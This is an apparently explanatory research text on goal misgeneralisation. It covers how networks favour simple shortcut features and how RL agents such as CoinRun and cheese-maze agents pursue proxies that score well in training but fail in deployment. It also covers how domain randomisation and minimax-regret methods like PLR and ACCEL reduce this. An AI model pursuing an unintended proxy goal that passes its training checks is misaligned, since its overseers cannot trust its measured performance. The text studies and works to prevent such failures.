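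This model gives the network its two features ready-made. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a related result for a two-layer network that has to form its features during training. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share α of the examples, and the rest are noise.

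Early in training, the weights for XOR and those for the shortcut grow by similar proportions at each step. But the shortcut's weights also grow by a constant amount at each step, which is about √d times larger than the corresponding amount for XOR. The network soon predicts from the shortcut alone. Because it is then confidently right about nearly all the examples, the gradients become small and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

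LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% on the others. This holds even after roughly as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

Their proof requires α to shrink towards zero as d grows, so it covers only very reliable shortcuts. When they simulated training with d = 100 and a large enough fixed α, the network did learn XOR and eventually classified both groups of examples correctly. The shortcut's weights first grew too large and then fell, which let the XOR weights grow. But some neurons kept responding to the shortcut, so a network that has learned the intended rule may still contain the unintended one.

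The researchers also analyse a single idealised neuron. Once the shortcut's weights have levelled off, the neuron's XOR weights grow at the rate 2α(1 − α) ln((1 − α)/α). This rate is about 0.40 when α is 10% and 0.09 when α is 1%, so XOR takes more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut when the exceptions are rarer. A trainer who relies on a few distinguishing cases should expect a long training run.

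### Regularisation and model size

Regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, favours simple solutions, so it can affect how much a model relies on a shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study this effect in linear regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. Each input has a core feature, such as a boat, which alone determines the label, and a spurious feature, such as the blue background that tends to appear with boats. They measure reliance on the background by replacing the boat with an unrelated object and checking how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label.

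Without a penalty, and with enough data to determine all the weights, the regression's expected reliance on the feature that does not account for the label is zero. The two features do not always occur together, so their effects can be separated. With a penalty on the squared weights, spreading the weight over both features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one.

The pattern appears even in the smallest case, with one core feature and one spurious feature whose correlation is 0.8. Bombari and Mondelli's formula gives a reliance of 0.64τ/((1 + τ)² − 0.64), where τ is the effective strength of the penalty. Reliance is 0 without a penalty, 0.11 at τ = 0.1, and peaks at 0.2 when τ = 0.6. At that peak, the model gives the core feature a weight of 0.5 and the spurious one 0.25, although the correct weights are 1 and 0. A very strong penalty shrinks every weight, so reliance falls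 again, to 0.09 at τ = 5, but the model then predicts poorly overall.

Trainers usually choose the penalty that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, including plenty of data relative to the number of features, this penalty falls in the range where reliance on the shortcut is positive and still rising with the penalty. Using the background can lower the held-out loss as long as boats in the held-out data also tend to have blue backgrounds. The usual tuning procedure can therefore increase reliance on a shortcut without any sign of it in the held-out loss.

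Their results on model size apply to a network whose first layer has fixed random weights and whose last layer is the only one that learns. The width of the first layer has to grow faster than the number of training examples. They prove that such a network makes almost the same predictions as a linear regression with a penalty, even if the trainer sets no penalty. The strength of this built-in penalty depends on the activation function and on the ratio of input size to the number of training examples, but not on the width. So once the network is wide enough, widening it further should not make it rely more on the shortcut.

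In simulations without an explicit penalty, a common curved activation function produced an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model clearly relied on the spurious feature. The effective penalty fell to about 0.005 with a nearly linear activation function, and the model relied on the spurious feature almost not at all. Ordinary two-layer networks trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks also relied on the spurious feature without any explicit penalty. This fits the theory, although the proof does not cover networks whose first layer learns.

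### Whether the bias is unavoidable

Some researchers describe the preference for simple features as built into neural networks. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises theoretical work that found a bias towards available features to be inevitable in networks that use ReLU, a standard activation function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The same work found no such bias in linear models. The bias comes from how the network's parameters determine its function, since even untrained networks with random weights favour simple functions. Bombari and Mondelli, however, found that linear models avoid the spurious feature only when there is no penalty.

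If the bias comes from the network's design, a different design might change it. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by letting an algorithm design the activation function. The function is made of straight lines joining about 50 points. An inner loop trains a network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusts the heights of the points so that the trained networks do better on separate validation data.

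The experiment on shortcuts used images that each combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph of an object such as an animal or a vehicle. In training, both pictures always matched the label, so either was enough to predict it. A network with ReLU used only the digit. When only the photograph matched the label, the network's accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance.

The researchers then designed one activation function to favour the digit and another to favour the photograph. Networks trained with these functions shifted towards the corresponding picture, although the training images and procedure were the same. This is direct evidence that the activation function can affect which of two perfect fits a network learns. It also counts against the idea that gradient descent alone makes the bias inevitable.

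This result does not contradict the theoretical claim about ReLU networks, because the networks that used the photograph had a different activation function. Both findings attribute the bias to the architecture. The word "inevitable" is accurate for ReLU networks but too strong for neural networks in general.

The practical gain is limited. Even with the function designed for photographs, networks recognised photographs less well than a network trained on images where only the photograph matched the label. With enough further training, the networks using this function also went back to relying mainly on the digit. The digit matched the label in every image these networks were trained on, so α was 0. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, by contrast, long training favoured the more complex rule because the shortcut failed on some examples.

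Designing the activation function also required validation images in which only the photograph matched the label. A trainer who has such images could add them to the training set instead.

Removing simplicity bias altogether would also be a mistake for many tasks. When Teney and colleagues optimised the activation function for ordinary image classification, starting from ReLU, the result closely resembled a widely used smooth version of ReLU, and accuracy barely improved. The best level of complexity varied across 16 tabular datasets.

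The type of network also matters. In Paren's parity experiments, transformers were less affected by noisy labels but had trouble learning complex features, even highly predictive ones. Simple fully connected networks showed the opposite pattern and improved steadily with more data. A transformer may therefore be more likely than a fully connected network to learn a simple proxy that is right most of the time. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and used a different learning rate and regularisation.

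### How often a proxy earns reward

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of predictivity is how often pursuing a proxy earns reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that if training rarely includes cases that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, a policy that pursues the proxy is close to optimal by the usual standard of average reward. Suppose the intended policy always earns 1 point, while the proxy policy earns 1 in ordinary cases and 0 in distinguishing cases. If distinguishing cases make up 1% of training (α = 1%), the policies average 1 and 0.99, so training favors the intended policy only slightly.

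The size of the loss matters as much as its frequency. If the proxy policy scored 50 points less than the intended one in each distinguishing case, the gap at the same α would be 0.5 points. A trainer should therefore estimate how often each proxy on the list fails in training and how much reward it loses each time. Even a clear loss doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the intended target, since agents sometimes pursue a proxy that earns noticeably less reward.

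An agent's own behaviour also determines which experiences it learns from. A few early discoveries of a rewarded proxy can be enough for training to strengthen it, as in Liu and colleagues' coding experiments. The starting policy's chance of reaching each target therefore plays a role similar to availability. A trainer can measure this chance by running the untrained or partly trained system and counting how often it reaches each target.

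The results on compression, XOR and regression all come from supervised learning, so applying them to CoinRun takes some guesswork. Running right is probably easier to learn than looking for coins, because it does not require the agent to recognise any particular object. It also always worked in training. These two reasons would explain why the agent learned to run right, but such reasons are easy to find once the result is known.

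### Predictions made before training and explanations found afterwards

The claim that a network will use the more available feature is a prediction only if someone measures availability separately. Otherwise, one can call whichever feature the network uses the more available one. Marty and colleagues come closest to measuring it separately. They calculated each switch point from networks trained on one feature at a time, without using the behaviour of the networks they wanted to predict. They do not say that they fixed the predictions before running the main experiments, so this was a test against independent measurements but perhaps not strictly a forecast.

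Their method also needs a complete list of candidate features and a way to shuffle each one without changing the others. This is easy with colours and watermarks that the experimenters added themselves. In most real data, features overlap and are only partly predictive, and Marty and colleagues expect that a learner may then blend several features instead of switching from one to another. The measurements also take a lot of computation, since each data point requires training a new network from scratch, so they used only small images and a fully connected network with two hidden layers.

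Other theories are less useful for prediction before training. Fazla and Hashemi treat the strengths β_s and β_c as unknowns and do not define them further. Under their formula, lowering q works against the shortcut, but the formula doesn't give the threshold for a particular dataset. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem does predict the outcome in advance, but only for data whose structure they specified completely. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) makes a similar point about earlier measures of simplicity bias, which all relied on carefully controlled datasets. According to Teney and colleagues, predicting before training how well an architecture suits a dataset is an open problem.

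A trainer can still apply the idea behind the compression test on a small scale. For each candidate that can be isolated, the trainer can build a dataset in which only that feature predicts the label, train on larger and larger subsets, and measure how quickly the held-out loss falls. The trainer can also count how often the candidate fails in the real training data. A proxy that the network learns from a few hundred examples and that almost never fails belongs near the top of the list of likely targets. The pilot runs should use the same architecture, activation function and regularisation as the final system, because changing any of these can change the ranking. If the final system will start from a pretrained model, the pilot runs should too, because earlier training can make a complex rule much easier to learn.

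## Randomising the training distribution, and how much is enough

A trainer who has ranked the likely proxies can change the training distribution so that those proxies fail more often. In reinforcement learning the standard tool is domain randomisation, which means training on situations whose properties a program draws at random from a fixed, deliberately wide distribution. It has four steps:

1. Choose the properties to vary, such as the friction of a floor, the colour of a wall or the position of a coin.
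2. Choose a range for each property, and how often each value in the range should come up.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every property and build the situation from those values.
4. Train the policy to earn the highest average reward over all the situations drawn this way.

Let ξ stand for the drawn values, p for the distribution they come from, and J(π; ξ) for the expected reward of policy π in the situation that ξ describes. Training searches for the π that maximises E[J(π; ξ)], where E is the average over draws of ξ from p. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a family of simulators, with each episode using one member.

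### Origins in robotics

The method comes from robotics, where trial and error on real machines is slow and sometimes dangerous, and simulators are fast but inaccurate. The usual reference is *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017), although a few earlier groups had varied the physics or scenery of their simulators. Tobin and colleagues trained networks only on simulated images to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. Each simulated image had a slightly different camera position, new lighting and up to ten other objects on the table, and every surface had a random colour, gradient or checker pattern. The images looked nothing like real photographs, but the team hoped that, with enough variety, the network would handle real images as one more variation.

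On 480 real photographs, the detectors located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot using two of the best detectors picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts.

Tobin and colleagues also chose each object's texture at random, independently of its shape, so the network couldn't use colour as a shortcut and had to rely on shape and size.

They also retrained the networks with one kind of variation missing at a time. Without random image noise, the results hardly changed. Without camera variation, the average error for an object alone on the table rose from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. Leaving the other objects out of the training images had the largest effect. Networks trained that way did nearly as well when the target was alone, with an error of 1.5 cm, but when other objects were present their error was 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. One plausible reason is that, with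 only one object on the table, "find the object" fits the training images as well as "find the cone" does.

Two years later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used the method to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, and automated the choice of range for each randomised property (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). Training starts in a single simulated environment, calibrated to the real hand. From time to time, the program sets one property to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. It moves that edge outwards if average performance is above an upper threshold, and inwards if it is below a lower one. The distribution therefore changes during training, unlike in ordinary domain randomisation. The researchers trained the policy for several months, on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

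"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" compared the two ways of choosing ranges on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 times. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. Each policy had only ten real trials, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the simulated scores clearly did not predict which policy would do better on the real hand.

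Randomisation made an even bigger difference to the network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. Without it, the network's average error in judging the cube's orientation was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With it, the error rose to 6.5° on simulated images but fell to 7.8° on real ones, which was low enough to be usable.

### Current practice

Domain randomisation is now a built-in option in robot-training software. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) used the tools in Isaac Lab, a simulation toolkit. It varied fewer properties than a comparable recent project, but over wider ranges, which made the settings easier to tune. Varying the robot's initial motion was especially useful because the policy then found stable forward riding almost at once. Varying the strength of the motors' response brought no clear benefit. Policies trained with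 and without randomisation performed about equally well in simulation, which is another reason to test outside it.

The properties worth randomising depend on the task, so a list from one project is a poor guide to the next. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested five properties on robot arms controlled by models that take in images and written instructions. Varying camera position and table height helped more than varying background, lighting or clutter, and varying all five worked best on the real robot. Tobin and colleagues had found only a modest benefit from varying the camera, and they had kept the table height fixed because a single uncalibrated camera gives too little information to measure it.

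In the newer study, randomising the background for every frame instead of once per episode raised real-world success by up to about 13%. Doing the same for the camera position raised it by roughly 3% to 8%.

Even a moderate range of variation can help. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated four-rotor drone to balance a pendulum, varying the drone's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% either way. The policy trained with this variation earned less reward during training than one trained with fixed values (398 against 428). It earned more over 1,000 test episodes with varied physics (643 against 440), although rewards differed a lot from episode to episode.

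These projects mainly concern capability failures, such as a robot falling over on an unexpectedly slippery floor. Preventing goal misgeneralisation also requires variety, but the right property has to vary.

### Breaking the link between proxy and reward

The CoinRun levels already used domain randomisation, since their layouts varied widely. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so α was 0, and the agent learned to run to the right.

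Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When the placement was random in 2% of the levels (about 2,000 of 100,000), the agents were much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end. Larger shares made this failure even less frequent.

However, a randomly placed coin does not always make a distinguishing case. If the coin lies on the route to the end wall, an agent that only runs right collects it and earns full reward. α in this experiment was therefore somewhat below 2%.

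Randomisation helps when it varies the proxy independently of the reward, and a wide range of values is not enough. If a level generator varied the length of the levels but always put the coin at the end, the coin's coordinates would range widely, yet running to the end would work every time. Tobin and colleagues' random textures worked because the program chose an object's colour without regard to whether that object was the target. Scoring each listed proxy on a sample of the randomised situations gives an estimate of its α, which can be close to 0 even when every property in the simulator varies.

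Rare combinations can also keep α low. Suppose a proxy fails only when three independently drawn properties all fall in the top tenth of their ranges. The ranges include these distinguishing cases, but they make up only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of training. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about physical properties, that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near it.

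### Proxies that fail often and persist anyway

An agent can keep relying on a proxy even when the proxy is an imperfect guide throughout training. In a follow-up to the maze experiment where the cheese was always in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, enlarging the region in steps from size 1 (the corner alone) to size 16. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

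This result is evidence that inductive biases do more than break ties between policies that earn the same reward, contrary to a common view of training. Suppose the cheese appears anywhere in the 5 × 5 squares nearest the corner. A mouse that runs to the exact corner and stops will often miss the cheese, so it earns less than a mouse that goes to the cheese. If biases only broke ties, the agent should learn to go to the cheese wherever it is, but agents trained this way don't do so reliably. The network seems to learn several partial goals, perhaps heading for the corner from far away and for the cheese when it is close, even though the corner goal alone would not earn full reward.

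Another problem with the strict picture is that, if reward always came first, training should produce a network that has memorised the best route through every training level, and hardly anyone expects that.

However, the objection is stronger against single goals than against whole policies. As long as the cheese is always in the corner region, the policy "head for the corner region, then go to any cheese nearby" can earn about as much as the intended one, and the two behave alike in nearly every training level. So they are nearly tied, and only cheese outside the region would break the tie. The proxy "go to the corner" looks like a poor fit because it leaves out what the mouse does on arrival. A trainer who lists only simple proxies could therefore conclude that α is high, even though it is close to 0 for a slightly more complicated proxy.

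Langosco and colleagues' result fits this reading, since enlarging the region leaves fewer places where the combined policy could go wrong. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports a related experiment in which most training levels had the cheese in the corner and the rest had it somewhere in a square region around the corner. When tested on mazes with cheese anywhere, agents trained with domain randomisation scored poorly however large the region was.

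### When a proxy-following policy counts as trained

The tie-breaking picture also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest possible reward. In practice, training stops when the policy is good enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves what this slack allows. Suppose every policy earns between 0 and 1 in each level. The theorem uses four numbers:

- ε is the training error, the amount by which a policy's average reward may fall short of the best possible average while the policy still counts as trained.
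- α is the share of distinguishing cases in training.
- β is their share in deployment, which is larger than α.
- C is a lower bound on the loss. In each distinguishing case, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly earns more than C less than the best policy would.

In all the other levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly also earns the highest possible reward. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, some policy counts as trained but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best possible reward there by more than βC.

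The proof constructs such a policy. It follows the proxy in every level, and in each distinguishing level it does so in a way that loses more than C. It loses nothing in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. These levels make up a share α of training, so the policy's average training shortfall is at most α, which is no more than ε, and it counts as trained. In deployment they make up a share β, so its average shortfall exceeds βC.

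For example, suppose that distinguishing cases make up α = 1% of training and β = 90% of deployment, and that following the proxy loses more than 0.8 of reward in each. Suppose also that the trainer tolerates a shortfall of ε = 0.02. The training shortfall is at most 0.01, half of what the trainer tolerates. The deployment shortfall is above 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the loss is about the same in every distinguishing case, the deployment shortfall is β/α = 90 times the training shortfall. A trainer who sees an average reward within 0.01 of the maximum has little reason to suspect a problem.

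This answers part of the objection about ties. Inductive bias determines which policy the learner finds among all those within ε of the best, not only among exact ties. The learner can therefore end up following a proxy even if doing so loses some reward in training, and less thorough training leaves more room for bias. But the theorem doesn't predict which of these policies the learner will find. It only shows that the training score doesn't rule out one that follows a proxy.

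Raising α above ε does not guarantee safety either. If the loss is 0.8 in each distinguishing case, a policy that always follows the proxy no longer counts as trained once α exceeds 2.5%, because α × 0.8 is then above 0.02. But at α = 10%, a policy that follows the proxy in a quarter of the distinguishing cases still passes, because 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.02. Its shortfall in deployment would be 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.18. Something like this seems to happen. In tests that moved the cheese through 122 positions in a single maze, some trained agents had blind spots, where they did badly despite finding the cheese at other positions.

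The theorem also makes the strong assumptions that the trainer can train on distinguishing cases, where the proxy and the intended goal disagree, and that the reward in those cases is correct. A game or simulator usually meets the first assumption. The second can fail because these cases are unusual and nobody has checked the reward in them.

### Measured thresholds

To find out how large α has to be in practice, the same researchers built three small maze games in which they could set it exactly. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0 and 100% for comparison, and scored the trained agents only on distinguishing levels. Agents with low scores still did well in ordinary levels and pursued the proxy capably in distinguishing levels, so their failures were mainly goal misgeneralisation rather than a loss of skill.

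The table shows roughly how many distinguishing levels domain randomisation needed in each game, with CoinRun added for comparison.

| Game | Proxy | Share of special levels that prevented or greatly reduced the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect more keys than there are chests to open | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
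| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Move right | 2%, with no smaller positive share tested |

The 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule, because it would have been too little in two of the maze games. It isn't a measured threshold for CoinRun either, because Langosco and colleagues did not test any share between 0 and 2%.

The dish game shows how much the threshold depends on which features the network can use easily. The agent sees each maze as a stack of grids, and in the main experiment six grids showed the dish while only one showed the cheese. This made the dish more available, in the sense used for simplicity bias. With only one grid for the dish, domain randomisation was fairly robust even at small values of α. Each extra set of grids for the dish made the agents more likely to pursue it, even though the mazes and rewards stayed the same.

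Longer training can also make up for rare distinguishing cases, but only to a point. This benefit is consistent with Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. In the dish game with α at 0.1%, agents still pursued the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training continued. At lower values of α, extra training helped less and less, and even 1,500 million steps were not enough.

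A sensible way to choose α is to measure it on a small version of the task. The trainer builds levels that separate the likely proxies from the intended target, trains agents with several different shares of these levels, and tests them on a separate set made up entirely of distinguishing cases, because ordinary held-out levels contain too few of them. The small version should also present the proxy to the network in the same way as the full task, since the dish experiment shows that changing the presentation alone can shift the threshold.

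Training can include too many distinguishing levels. In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on these levels, which have many keys and few chests, did poorly in ordinary levels with few keys and many chests, because those levels were now outside the training distribution. Mixing the two kinds of level avoids this, and in these games 10% distinguishing levels was about enough.

### What wide randomisation costs

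Wider ranges make learning harder. Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at four different widths, and training took longer with wider ranges. The policy whose ranges widened gradually learned much faster than any of these four. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that training from scratch would never succeed on a hard enough task with wide enough ranges, because the policy would almost never earn a reward to learn from.

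Wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious, because the policy is optimal for a training distribution in which hazards are more common than in the real world. Imagine a walking robot that cannot tell in advance whether the floor is slippery. A fast gait earns 10 points on a normal floor and loses 30 on a slippery one, while a slow gait earns 6 on either. If 5% of the training floors are slippery, the fast gait averages 8 points and training favours it. If 20% are slippery, the fast gait averages 2 points, and the robot learns to walk slowly. On real floors that are almost never slippery, it earns nearly 4 points less on average than it would with the fast gait.

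*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured this trade-off by how far a humanoid robot's forward speed differed from the commanded speed. The typical error was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ranges and 0.27 with wide ones. Sideways movement and turning hardly changed, so a range that is too wide may worsen only part of a robot's behaviour. The *Physical AI* survey adds that overly broad ranges can produce cautious policies without fixing the failures seen in deployment.

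A policy that can identify its situation does not have to compromise as much. The robot hand's policy had a form of memory for this reason, and Akkaya and colleagues found signs that it adjusted its behaviour during use to the particular hand and cube. In the walking example, a robot that could detect whether its feet slipped during the first few steps could start slowly and then speed up.

Caution is less of a problem when the trainer varies a property only to break its link with a proxy. Moving the coin from level to level does not force the agent to compromise, because the agent can see where the coin is, and going to it is the best policy in every level. The difficulty is then knowing which property to vary.

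Randomisation doesn't cover a property that the trainer never thought to vary. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that the real system may lie outside the chosen ranges, and that results can depend heavily on which properties the trainer picks. A trainer can at least check physical properties by measuring the real robot, but with proxies there may be nothing to measure until the system has gone wrong. When Tobin and colleagues trained networks without other objects on the table, the networks located a lone object almost as well as the full method did, and the difference appeared only when the table was cluttered.

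## Searching for the training cases that expose an unintended target

Domain randomisation draws each kind of situation at a fixed rate, however badly the policy handles it. If trainers knew the proxy, they could add more cases where it fails. Otherwise, they can have a program search for situations in which the current policy earns much less reward than it could, and train the policy on those more often. The search doesn't require an explanation of why the policy does badly there.

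Researchers call this approach unsupervised environment design. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as a game between a student, which learns the task, and a teacher, which supplies the levels. Domain randomisation is the special case in which the teacher gives every level the same value and therefore picks at random. To find unintended targets, the teacher can instead pick levels where the student has high regret.

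### Regret in two levels

Regret is how much less reward a policy earns in a level than the best possible policy would. If V(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ, the regret is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, and its policy is to run to the top left corner and wait there.

| Level | Best possible reward | Reward of the corner policy | Regret |
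|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A policy that pursues any proxy perfectly has no regret in levels where doing so also earns the highest possible reward. In levels where it earns less, its regret equals the reward it gives up. Sorting levels from highest to lowest regret therefore puts those that distinguish the proxy from the intended target first. An agent that still lacks basic skills also has regret in ordinary levels, so the sorting is more informative about proxies once the agent has learned those skills.

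Searching for low reward instead of high regret does not work. If walls block every path to the cheese, every policy earns 0, so the level has the lowest possible reward but no regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested a search for low reward in the cheese mazes. For most training distributions, about 80% of the levels the search collected were unsolvable, while about 18% of ordinary levels were. The agents learned so little that they did badly even with the cheese in the corner.

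### Minimax expected regret

The formal objective is to find the policy that achieves

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ),

where Λ is any distribution over levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret under it. In words, the policy should have the lowest possible regret after an opponent who knows the policy has chosen the levels. This opponent is usually called the adversary. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the adversary can do no better than to pick the single worst level every time. The objective thus amounts to making the largest regret in any level as small as possible.

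*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves (Theorem 2) that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average reward in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of levels deployment contains.

If policies can observe the whole level, some policy acts optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and its average regret over any mix of levels is also at most ε.

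This bound does not depend on α or the proxy. In the earlier example with 1% distinguishing cases, a policy could lose only 0.01 of reward or less in training but more than 0.72 in deployment. That policy has a regret above 0.8 in some levels, so it would not count as trained under the new objective with ε = 0.02. Any policy that did count would lose at most 0.02 in deployment.

The contrast is partly a matter of definition, because ε now limits the worst case rather than the average. A policy that does nearly perfectly in every level also does nearly perfectly on any mix of them, but finding such a policy is hard. The theorem provides a training objective that doesn't require a list of proxies. The researchers also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels is within ε of the optimum for this objective.

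### What the guarantee assumes

As with Theorem 1, the trainer has to be able to generate the distinguishing cases, and the reward in them has to be correct. Theorem 2 covers every shift within the level space but none outside it. If a CoinRun level generator can only put the coin at the end, an agent that runs to the right has no regret in any level the generator can produce.

A mistake in the reward matters more when the search is guided by regret than under domain randomisation. If a rare level rewards something the trainers did not want, a policy that behaves as intended has high regret there, so the search will keep returning to that level.

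The theorem also assumes an adversary that always finds the level with the highest regret. If the adversary can fall short of that regret by up to η, the possible loss in deployment grows from ε to ε + η. With ε = 0.02 and η = 0.3, the guarantee allows a loss of 0.32.

Finally, the policy must be able to see which level it is in. The walking robot from earlier earns 10 points with its fast gait on a normal floor and loses 30 on a slippery one, while its slow gait earns 6 on both. If the robot cannot see the floor's condition and must commit to one gait, the fast gait has a regret of 36 on slippery floors and the slow gait has a regret of 4 on normal ones. Minimising worst-case regret therefore selects the slow gait, and the robot gives up 4 points even where floors are never slippery. A more general version of the theorem adds this kind of gap to ε. The researchers point out that a refined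 objective, which ranks policies by more than their worst case, can deal with the problem.

### Prioritised level replay and ACCEL

No program can check every level, so practical methods keep a collection of promising ones, called a buffer. The robust version of prioritised level replay (PLR) alternates between searching and training:

1. In a search round, it draws a batch of new levels from the ordinary training distribution and runs the current policy in them without training on the results.
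2. It estimates the policy's regret in each new level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. The buffer held 4,096 levels in the experiments.
3. In a training round, it draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with high estimated regret, and trains the policy on them.
4. It updates the estimates for those levels. Once the policy has mastered a level, its regret there falls and the level makes room for others.

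In the experiments, PLR ran about two search rounds for every training round. PLR can only replay levels that the original generator has produced.

ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) adds an editing step after each training round. It makes 12 small random changes to the levels it has just used, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimates the policy's regret in the edited levels and keeps those with high estimates, so one useful level can produce many similar ones.

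Copying matters most when distinguishing levels are very rare. By a rough count from the experiments' settings, domain randomisation uses about 1.6 million levels in a run of 200 million steps. At α = 0.001%, only about 16 of them are distinguishing, and the agent trains on each once. ACCEL draws about as many new levels, but it can keep a distinguishing one and fill much of the buffer with variants of it.

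### Two ways to estimate regret

Both algorithms need to know the best possible reward in a level, which is usually unknown. The experiments used two solutions. One subtracts the current policy's average reward from the highest reward the agent has earned in that level during training. The other subtracts it from the true maximum, which an exact solver computes. In the cheese mazes, the solver finds the shortest path to the cheese. In the Keys and Chests game, it compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting the keys and opening the chests. Few real tasks have such a solver, so it stands in for better estimates than are usually available.

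The regret estimate based on the best reward so far depends on luck. Suppose the mouse always runs to the corner and has never reached the cheese in a certain level. The best reward so far and the current average are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 1. The level therefore drops out of the buffer. If the mouse had reached the cheese there by chance even once, the estimate would have been close to 1.

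### Results in three mazes

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested these methods and plain randomisation in the same three maze games and over the same range of α, from 0.001% to 10%.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method was robust at α = 1%, and some remained robust below that. Plain randomisation needed an α of about 10% to be robust. ACCEL with the exact solver was robust in all three games at every positive α tested. PLR using the best reward so far was the least robust of the regret-based methods.

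The researchers also counted the distinguishing levels that each method selected, to check that the search worked for the intended reason. In almost every case, the methods selected these levels at a rate far above α. That rate fell as α fell, because PLR and this version of ACCEL can only work with the distinguishing levels they draw.

In Cheese on a Dish, showing the dish in more of the agent's input grids made plain randomisation much more likely to fail. The regret-based methods performed about equally well regardless of how many grids showed the dish, and selected distinguishing levels at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that the extra grids affect what the agent learns but do not make high-regret levels harder to find. If so, a trainer would not need to know in advance how available a proxy is.

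The search roughly doubled the running time in this game, from 40 to 80 minutes per run, but extra computation alone does not explain the advantage. At the lower values of α, plain randomisation with 1,500 million training steps still did worse than most regret-based methods with 200 million.

These results are weaker than the guarantee in Theorem 2, because every method except ACCEL with the exact solver failed at some positive α in at least one game.

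### The failure in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than plain randomisation when it used the highest reward so far to estimate regret, mainly because the estimate was poor. Ordinary levels in this game have three keys and ten chests, and distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so the agent can open at most three chests in either. When the maze has ten chests, an agent holding a key soon comes across one, and the highest reward so far can get close to the true maximum. When there are only three, the agent rarely does well by chance, so the highest reward so far stays low and the level appears to have little regret.

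The search then fails to prioritise distinguishing levels. This affected ACCEL even more than PLR, probably because ACCEL fills the buffer with edited copies of levels that the estimate ranks too high. ACCEL worked well in the same game with the exact solver, which supports this explanation.

A trainer should therefore test the regret estimate before relying on it. On a small version of the task with a known solution, the trainer can compare estimated with true regret and check whether the estimate is lowest in the levels that are hardest to solve by accident. The trainer can also inspect the levels in the buffer. If they share a feature that ordinary levels lack, the current policy may be following a proxy that nobody had listed.

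### When training contains no distinguishing levels

At α = 0, the generator never produces a distinguishing level, so replay alone cannot help. The edits in the main experiments could not create one either, because they never moved the cheese out of the corner or changed the number of chests. They moved walls, the mouse and, in Keys and Chests, individual keys and chests.

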